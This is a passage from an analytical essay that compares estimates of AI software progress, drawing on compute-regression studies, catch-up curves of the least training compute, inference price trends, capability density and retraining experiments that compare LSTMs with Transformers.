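Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and c is its training compute. The logit transformation, ln(y/(1 − y)), turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The term δ_t is the same for all models released in one period and captures software progress that developers share. All models from one developer have the same ν_j, which captures that developer's own advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε captures whatever is particular to a model.

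A tenfold increase in compute raises logit(y) by 0.789. Being released in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) instead of the first (October 2022 to September 2023) raises it by 0.692, the same as increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. Mertens and colleagues do not turn this into a yearly rate, but the middles of the two periods are 19.5 months (1.625 years) apart, so the yearly factor is 7.5^(1/1.625), or about 3.5×. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the shared gain was 11×, or about 4.4× a year.

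However, a steady rate of 3.5× a year fits the data poorly. The middle period's coefficient is 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's. Taken literally, these estimates imply that all the shared progress had happened by early 2024. The standard errors are large enough that progress may have continued after that, but the estimates provide no evidence that it did.

The 7.5× estimate is also sensitive to the estimated effect of compute. It ranges from 2.3× to 11× a year when that coefficient is varied across its 95% interval and the period effect is held fixed. The choice of models matters even more. Restricting the regression to 122 models from ten major developers reduces the total gain from 7.5× to 2.2×, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The gain is 1.7× for the half of those models with less compute and about 50× for the other half. This could mean that new methods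 help large models more, but each half has only 61 models. When Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute change over time in the full dataset, it rose slightly in later periods, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The shared gain is only part of software progress as usually defined. If one developer finds a better method and keeps it secret, the benefit appears in ν_j or ε rather than in the shared gain. Efficiency varies widely between developers and between models from the same developer. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, and on MATH the ratio is 186.

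These numbers support Whitfill's objection to assuming equal software across developers. They also show that direct observation can easily pick up something other than progress over time. If two models from one company can differ by a factor of 41, the model that reaches a score with the least training compute may be unusually efficient, or its developer may have aimed it at that kind of test.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the models that needed the least training compute to reach a given score. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro, after the correction for guessing, with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Even if that reduction took the whole period from January 2023, when a model first passed 15%, to the end of the data in March 2025, the compute needed fell about 6-fold a year. In the regression, shared progress and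 Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally to the reduction.

The 50-fold figure probably overstates the saving. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs, and the 10^21.4 FLOP leaves out the compute for the larger model. Mertens and colleagues also mention a reduction of close to 8,000-fold, or more than 60× a year, when they include small developers, but they do not show it in detail. That reduction implies that a model reached the score with less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A figure that low could easily come from unrecorded training compute or from training aimed at the test.

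### Why compute can dominate at the frontier

The best-known finding of Mertens and colleagues seems to contradict fast software progress. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute. They compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the best of the last period, GPT-4.5 (84.6%), an improvement of 2.5 on the logit scale. Compute accounts for 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and the developer's advantage for 0.3. The difference between the model-specific terms subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 uses compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B does relative to Meta's.

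But software could improve 3.5× a year, which is fast by any ordinary standard, and still account for a small share of progress if compute grew much faster. By their estimates, training compute grew about 5,000-fold between these two models, while shared software progress was worth 7.5×. On a log scale, compute makes up 81% of the combined increase.

The share also depends on the two models chosen. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, well within the first period, so Llama 2 70B was not really the frontier. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, comes from a website's estimates, which Mertens and colleagues consider highly uncertain. If training compute had followed Epoch AI's frontier trend of 5× a year, it would have grown only about 14-fold over the 19.5 months between the periods. With the same 7.5× from software, compute's share would be 56%, close to the shares from the other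 two studies. Tadepalli calculates that compute accounts for 54% of the growth in time horizons, using Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, and 48% of the growth in capability on the Rosetta Stone scale.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that website. The frontier comparison then ends with DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5 on the logit scale against 0.7 for shared progress. The components they report for this comparison do not add up to their reported total, so the split is approximate, but compute still contributes more. They also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute these use to answer a question. Adding back the ten they had excluded made frontier progress depend less on training compute.

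Below the frontier, compute is falling instead of rising, so all the progress must come from software. The same regression can therefore attribute most of GPT-4.5's lead to compute and all of Minitron 4B's reduction in compute to software.

### Training to the test

All three studies treat a higher score as higher capability. But developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train their models on similar problems. If scores rise faster than real ability, software progress looks faster than it is, because the extra points require little extra compute. This is a particular concern for the 809 models because developers could see which tests counted toward Hugging Face's leaderboard. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics, which would help explain the larger gain on MATH. Such training can make a model truly better at mathematics, but the gain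 is weaker evidence of how much compute general capability requires.

Ho and colleagues tried to measure this effect. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They estimated each model's capability once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

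This is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily miss a real effect, because it uses few benchmarks and a company can train for a test without publishing its score. A constant gap of 0.12 units would not affect the estimated rate, because it would raise old and new models' scores alike. But if the whole gap had appeared within one year, real software progress in that year would be about 0.18 units instead of 0.30, and the estimated rate would fall from 6× to about 3×. If the gap had appeared over two years, the rate would fall to about 4×. Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that overfitting to benchmarks makes him only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalize to some extent.

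### Post-training compute that the estimates miss

Benchmark scores include the gains from post-training, but the compute figures often leave post-training out. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Mertens and colleagues included fine-tuning tokens where they could find the figures and otherwise counted only pre-training. For models with both figures, including fine-tuning made little difference, but none of these were reasoning models, which can need much more post-training.

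Leaving out some compute would bias the trend only if the missing proportion changed. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training grows from 5% to 50% of all training compute in one year. A study that counts only pre-training would underestimate the newer model's compute by a factor of 2 and the older model's by a factor of only 1.05, so a measured gain of 6× would really be about 3.2×. An error that large could not repeat every year, because the missing share can't keep growing so fast. But the studies by Ho et al. and Whitfill et al. cover only a few years of frontier models, and reasoning models arrived near the end of that period.

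Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which avoids this error but also leaves out any software progress from reasoning training. Their estimate of 3.5× a year could therefore be too low for training as a whole, while the estimates that include reasoning models could be too high.

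## Tracking the least compute that reaches a given score

Most of the estimates so far depend on a separate estimate of how much extra compute improves a model. One way to avoid this is to look for later models that match an earlier one with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a level of capability and find the first model that reached it.
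2. Moving forward in time, keep each model that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. If the line falls by s a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s a year.
4. Repeat this at other levels and combine the slopes.

Hernandez and Brown used a single performance level, AlexNet's accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticised their result for depending on the choice of benchmark and target. Repeating the procedure at many levels shows how much that choice matters. Ho and colleagues did this and got rates from 2× to 400× a year. They put the method in an appendix because they had little trust in it, but Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a whole study on it.

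### Scher's estimates

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and his main analysis uses only those with compute estimates rated "confident" or "likely". He treats each level as a minimum score, so a model that scores 46 counts at every threshold up to 45. Ho and colleagues used narrow score bands instead.

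The last column shows how far the rate moves when Scher leaves out one model from the line and finds the record-setting models again.

| Minimum score | Models at or above it | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
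| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× | |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× | |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× | |

The median of these rates is 16× a year. Scher's headline figure of about 60× (57× before rounding) is a weighted mean of the slopes in orders of magnitude. He chose the weights by judgement, giving zero weight to thresholds of 50 and above. His forecast, which also takes other research into account, is catch-up progress of about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

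The weighted mean (60×) is higher than the median (16×) almost entirely because of two thresholds. Removing the threshold of 45 lowers the mean under Scher's weights to about 25×, and also removing the threshold of 25 lowers it to about 17×. The median is therefore a better summary of these lines than the weighted mean.

The twelve lines are also not independent. The lines for scores of 15, 20 and 25 all end on 15 July 2025, and those for 30 to 50 all end on 10 September 2025. A single unusually efficient model probably sets the end point of several lines.

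### Rates of 30,000× and 5¹²× a year

The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later, after falling about 330-fold, or 30,000-fold when extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. But Grok 3 accounts for only part of the steep decline, because the line still falls about 3,300-fold a year without it.

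Grok 4 and GPT-5, released about a month apart, show the effect of a short interval even more clearly. Their fivefold difference in compute implies a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million×, per year. If the compute needed falls by a factor q in m months, the yearly rate is q^(12/m), so a short interval also magnifies any error in q. If the true difference were 2.5-fold, which is well within the error of a compute estimate, the rate would drop to about 60,000×. Epoch AI doubts that this pair reflects software progress at all. xAI may simply have used more compute than it needed.

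Scher's main analysis leaves out Grok 4 because its compute estimate is too uncertain. When he included models with less certain estimates, the trend lines for score thresholds of 50 and above started with Grok 4 and gave rates from 145 million× to 26 quadrillion× a year. The median across all thresholds rose from 16× to 70×. The weighted mean barely changed, only because those thresholds have no weight. Using only the "confident" estimates, the median was 13× and the weighted mean 47×.

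### Whether inefficient giants drive the result

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the fast rates came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe the developers of these models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, a later model could use far less compute simply by avoiding that inefficiency. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up to Grok or Llama and another for catching up to GPT, Claude or Gemini, because an average of the two would not describe either case.

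Scher replied that Llama 3.1 405B affects only the line for a score of 25, and is not the most influential model on that line. The lines for 30, 35 and 40 include neither of the two giant models but still fall by 17×, 26× and 17× a year. When he repeated the whole analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×.

Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he thought a fall from 57× to 44× was large given that it probably came from Grok 3 alone. He also noticed that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model, had a large influence on the line for a score of 25. So an unusually efficient model at the end of a line can distort the rate as much as an inefficient one at the start.

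They still disagreed about how much to trust the method. Scher had argued that Ho and colleagues were wrong to relegate it to an appendix for lack of data, since their main estimate also relies on limited data, taking the effect of compute from only 12 models in three families. Shah answered that the main evidence against the method is its wide range of results, which depend heavily on choices that should hardly matter. Scher granted that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but said that even the lower results generally exceeded the 3× he had previously believed. In his table, the only rate below 3× comes from a line with two models. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress and thought 16× to 26× reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

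### Reasons the lines may be too steep

The method selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, so it also selects estimates that are too low. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year because of wrong figures for two models, which he then corrected. Ordinary noise also inflates the rate. Suppose ten models all needed the same compute, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates would on average be about three times too low. If the models came out over seven months, the data would seem to show software progress of about 6× a year, even though there was none.

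The lines for low scores also start too high. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier, weaker models lack scores or compute estimates. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scores 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. Missing models could also make the lines too shallow, if companies have released efficient models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute. Shah thinks missing data usually has this effect.

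The index probably favours recent models as well. Part of it tests tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Some older models' scores are estimates, and Scher does not know how Artificial Analysis made them. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores come from actual tests, gave a median of 17× and a weighted mean of 71×, so the estimated scores do not seem to explain the fast rates. This check does not address training aimed at benchmarks or test questions leaking into training data, both of which Shah expects to help later models more.

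Shah and Scher also differ on how to treat reasoning models. Scher considers reasoning training a software improvement, much like a better architecture. He also thinks running costs matter little for dangerous uses, citing a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good measure of a capability's cost, but reasoning models shift some of that cost to running the model. He thinks running costs do matter for tasks at the limit of what is economically useful. Scher's figures can still describe how much training compute a score requires, but they overstate how much the capability's total cost has fallen.

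### A comparison of two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and by 6, then adding 10% for post-training, gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about one-eleventh as much. It still beat the older model when it reasoned before answering.

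An elevenfold reduction in seven and a half months is about 47× a year. Scher notes that his trend of 57× a year would have predicted this reduction after 7.1 months, which is close to the actual time. But he chose these two models partly because both were near the best compute efficiency of their time, and the trend comes from models selected in the same way. Errors in the compute estimates would also change the result considerably. If the reduction were really 5.5-fold or 22-fold, the rate would be about 15× or 140× a year.

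The newer model produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. At the prices Scher considers most suitable, this cost $38 instead of $3.40. But reasoning cannot explain the whole gain in training efficiency, because Scher also compared the base versions, from before the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions and reason, and found them very close in capability. This comparison is more convincing because it shows a large reduction in training compute without relying on longer answers, though it covers only one pair of models from one company.

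### Why this measures catch-up progress

Every model on one of these lines after the first reaches a capability that already existed, so the lines measure catch-up progress, not frontier progress. Catch-up can be faster partly because a developer trying to reach a new level first may use more compute than necessary rather than wait for a more efficient method and risk letting a competitor get there first. Later developers can remove this excess, and the whole reduction appears as progress on the line, even though it may do little to improve the next frontier model.

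Scher includes models trained by distillation, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate. He argues that outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled, and that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones unless companies restrict access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees from Claude. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models and added another model family, their estimate fell only from 6× to about 5×, so distillation may not explain much of the difference between the two studies. But the compute figures for distilled models, such as Minitron 4B, leave out the larger teacher model. A low figure therefore shows how much compute a developer needs with access to a stronger model's outputs, which may be much less than a developer would need without that access.

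This distinction matters for regulation. *The Closing Window* supports its warning about unmonitored clusters with a range of 3× to 60× a year. Catch-up progress is the right kind of rate for that purpose, but the 60× figure is Scher's weighted mean, three times his central forecast.

Scher offered to bet on that forecast. Shah declined but gave his own forecast for comparison. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. They forecast the least training compute that any model would need to score 65 a year later.

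| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The forecasts are closer than one would expect from the argument, although Shah added that this target probably overstates what he would count as catch-up progress. Both came due on 29 September 2026. Settling them requires scores comparable with DeepSeek's 65.9, but Scher expected the tests in the index to change.

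## Estimates from the falling cost of running models

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but companies that sell access to a model publish what they charge. Researchers can therefore pick a benchmark score, find the lowest price at which any model reaches it, and follow that price over time. The price of running a benchmark is the product of three factors:

price = operations needed × hardware cost per operation × markup.

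Dividing the fall in price by the falls in hardware cost and markup gives the fall in operations needed to run a model, which is the part due to software. If the price falls by a factor of 10 in a year, hardware cost by 1.3 and markup by 2, then the operations needed fall by a factor of 10/(1.3 × 2), or about 3.8. The compute needed to train a model can fall faster or slower than this.

### From 4.6× to 3.2× a year

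Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to repair). They took the cheapest provider's prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model read and wrote during a test, taken from Epoch AI's records, to get the cost of the whole test. Price per token alone would understate the cost of reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per test because they write so much.

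For each benchmark they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) a year. Their main analysis drops any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

They repeated the fit with open-weight models only, to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download and serve these models, so no seller should be able to charge much more than the service costs. They assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. For GPQA Diamond, this gives 4.60 × 0.7 = 3.22.

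| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | too few models | | |

The hardware correction is slightly off. It relies on Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which lowers costs to 1/1.3, or 77%, of the previous year's level rather than to 70%. Dividing 4.60 by 1.3 gives 3.5×, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49× gives 3.1×. These differences are small compared with the 90% interval.

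The choice of models affects the estimate much more. When Gundlach and colleagues kept all the open-weight models, including those that earlier models had beaten, the price of a GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year. Correcting for hardware makes that 0.85×, which would mean software got slightly worse. On AIME the corrected figure was 1.9×. They suggest, plausibly, that many developers were aiming at other goals, such as speed. But dropping the beaten models can also create a trend where there is none, because it removes later models that happen to be expensive and keeps those that happen to be cheap. The 3× estimate is therefore too high for open models in general and may be somewhat too high for the best ones.

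The main estimate is also an average over very different rates. Among all models, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7×. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found that energy efficiency improved 3.1× from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held fixed. That is about 1.8× a year, much closer to the lowest band's rate than to the main estimate, although the two-year total looks similar to the main estimate.

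### What the corrections leave in

If competition explained the whole gap between all models and open-weight models, it would have cut prices by 1.15× a year based on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× based on AIME. Companies charge the same price per token for chemistry and algebra questions, so competition is unlikely to explain all of the difference between these two estimates. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, or the samples may be too small (35 open-weight observations for one benchmark and 30 for the other).

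Prices for open-weight models may not track costs closely either. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading AI usage as a commodity, claims that providers with spare capacity sell below marginal cost to win customers. A constant discount would not affect the trend, but a growing one would look like software progress.

Some of the remaining 3× may have causes other than models needing fewer operations. Better serving software can keep chips busier, which lowers the price of a token even if the model performs the same arithmetic. Chips' ability to run models can also improve faster than their arithmetic speed. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Gundlach and colleagues studied an earlier period, but if something similar happened then, a correction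 based on raw performance per dollar left part of the hardware gain in the software estimate.

### Price per token and price per task

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found much faster price falls in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The price per token at a fixed level of performance fell between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025.

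These are raw price falls, not adjusted for hardware or markups. Tadepalli points out that they also include savings that developers achieved by using extra training compute. Gundlach and colleagues give three more reasons why their own figures are lower: they count the tokens a model uses; they leave out the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast; and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

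Token use accounts for most of the elevenfold rise in testing cost between the two Qwen models that Scher compared.

More recent estimates differ on how fast prices are falling, even before any correction for hardware. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. He estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and then how the price of a given capability changed from month to month across all the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40% (1.7×, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 2.4×). Two months in 2025 account for half of the fall. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, and the upper end of the interval for those months is a decline of about 1.4× a year.

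Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Cottier et al. and Gundlach et al. track the models that offer the most for the money. But even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell fairly slowly, by 1.6× a year among models above the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3× among those above the 75th percentile. The usual estimates may therefore be higher partly because they include the earlier period.

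The index depends heavily on the sample and the capability scale. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, Zhu found that prices fell 7× a year, or about 22× when he gave more weight to the most used models. He also found signs that questions from six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his scale had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking but lowered the yearly price fall from 2.4× to 1.5× in one version of the index. A price index depends on the distances between models on the capability scale as well as their order, and the distances are far less certain.

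Buyers care about the price of a finished task, but the evidence on that is thinner. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this price because Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026. None of his current estimates can show whether the price is falling or rising. In Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits, and found that the price had fallen about 13× a year since 2023. Epoch AI repeated the figure in a September 2026 essay by Roodman and Lynette Bye. Removing hardware gains of 1.3× a year would leave 10× for software and markups together. Zhu's data can't be used to test the 13× figure because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

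These price falls all concern capabilities that some model already had. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, because leading models became larger and reasoned for longer. Among the best-value models, holding the price fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond. For longer tasks, however, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that capping AI spending at a fraction of what a person would cost did not slow growth in the length of task that models could complete.

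### Capability per parameter

The number of operations a model performs per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses, so researchers can also track how large a model must be to reach a given capability, without using prices. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by its actual number of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

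The group fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group used 29 open base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. That is a factor of 12 a year, several times the 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software. The group acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, so its densities are relative and depend on widely used benchmarks.

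The estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models, dating from September 2023 to June 2026, could recall. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed number of parameters should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even that rise would correspond to density growing by only about 1.3× a year. The paper accepts that density has increased on reasoning benchmarks and concludes that models have become better at using their parameters to reason, but not at storing facts in them. A factor of 12 a year may describe how fast the model size needed to solve a set of problems is shrinking, but it doesn't hold for everything a larger model can do.

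### Buying cheaper running with more training

Density and price can both improve without any gain in training efficiency. Suppose a developer makes a model a tenth the size and trains it on a hundred times as much text to keep its performance the same. Generating each token now takes a tenth of the operations, but training takes ten times as many, because training compute scales with parameters times tokens. A study of running costs would show a tenfold gain, while a study of training compute would show a tenfold loss, even though the software has not changed.

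Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), whose estimate Tadepalli cites, estimate that using one to two orders of magnitude more compute to train a model can reduce the compute needed to run it by roughly one order of magnitude. If the developers of cheap models increased their training compute 5× a year, as frontier developers have done, and used all of the increase to reduce running compute, the compute needed to run a model of fixed capability would fall between 2.2× and 5× a year with no software progress. They surely did not use all of it this way, and the substitution cannot continue indefinitely. Still, growth in training compute alone could produce a trend as fast as the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software.

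Tadepalli estimates that running efficiency improves 2.5× a year. He gets this by averaging the 3.22× with three estimates from training, giving the 3.22× half the weight. He also takes its closeness to the 2.7× from the 2024 study of language models as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. The trade weakens both uses of the figure. Similar rates for two different quantities do little to confirm each other. He also models what happens when the stock of chips stops growing, and any savings from ever larger training runs would then end.

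### Whether distillation explains the 3×

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the 3× figure for the fall in running costs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that most of this fall comes from distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a much bigger model.

A commenter objected that distillation should give small models a large gain only once, when developers first use it. After that, the small model in each new generation improves about as much as the large one, so distillation contributes nothing further unless the method itself improves.

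Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distills an older Claude model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills a newer, stronger Claude model into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models may get the same scores, because the better teacher can make up for the smaller size. The smaller model then takes 2.5 times fewer operations per token to run, although both developers distilled in the same way. The commenter accepted that this could work for small models of a fixed size.

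A one-off technique cannot sustain a trend by itself, as the objection holds, but Byrnes answers that continuing gains could come from the teacher models. His claim about the size of the effect is much weaker, since he offers no measurement of distillation's share and describes himself as far from an expert. Gundlach and colleagues, who count distillation as software progress, mention it as one possible reason why prices fell fastest for high scores. Another is the spread of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Price data alone cannot separate the two explanations.

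If Byrnes is right, the price of an existing capability falls partly because someone else has paid for a larger training run. The price would then fall more slowly once the best models stopped improving, even if developers kept distilling as well as they do now.

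## Retraining old and new architectures side by side

Price trends and benchmark records cannot cleanly separate better software from larger budgets. Researchers can avoid this problem by retraining an old design on the same text and with the same compute as a new one, measuring both the same way, and changing one component at a time. Any difference in the result then comes from that component. Whitfill's objection about selection doesn't apply, because the experimenters decide how much compute each design gets.

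The drawback of this method is that researchers train very small models and use a formula to extrapolate the results to large ones, because nobody retrains an outdated design with a frontier budget.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old and new architectures to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study of language models. Their main comparison is between LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to access the earlier tokens directly.

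### Changing one component at a time

The researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, trying several learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
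| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (optimizer) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (activation function) | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm (type of normalization) | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, position encoding marks where each token is in the text, and the activation function is the nonlinear step in each layer.

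These gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying gives 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. The measured gains come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs instead give 2.7 times for the first comparison and 5.9 times for the second, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but multiplying published gains would still overstate progress.

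They used estimates from other studies for changes they could not easily test at this scale: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, far less than 22,000×.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The rest of the gain could come from changes that help more in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web pages, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, although the LSTM runs all stayed below 10¹⁷. For each design they fitted

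L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A higher exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's advantage keeps widening.

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing that by C gives the Transformer's efficiency gain, which is proportional to

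C^(α_T/α_L − 1),

where α_T is the Transformer's exponent and α_L the LSTM's. For the modern Transformer, 0.093/0.067 − 1 is about 0.39, so ten times more compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the gains from the paper's first version as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 26× already involves some extrapolation, because matching that larger Transformer would take an LSTM nearly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than any of the LSTM runs used.

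The later refinements show little of this effect. The retro and modern Transformers have similar exponents, and changing the optimizer hardly altered how Transformers scaled. In these experiments, therefore, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers had an effect that depended strongly on scale.

### Extending the curves to 2023 budgets

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012:

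- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows a 2020 rule for model size;
- 3.7× from correcting that rule;
- 2.6× from changes whose benefit does not depend on scale.

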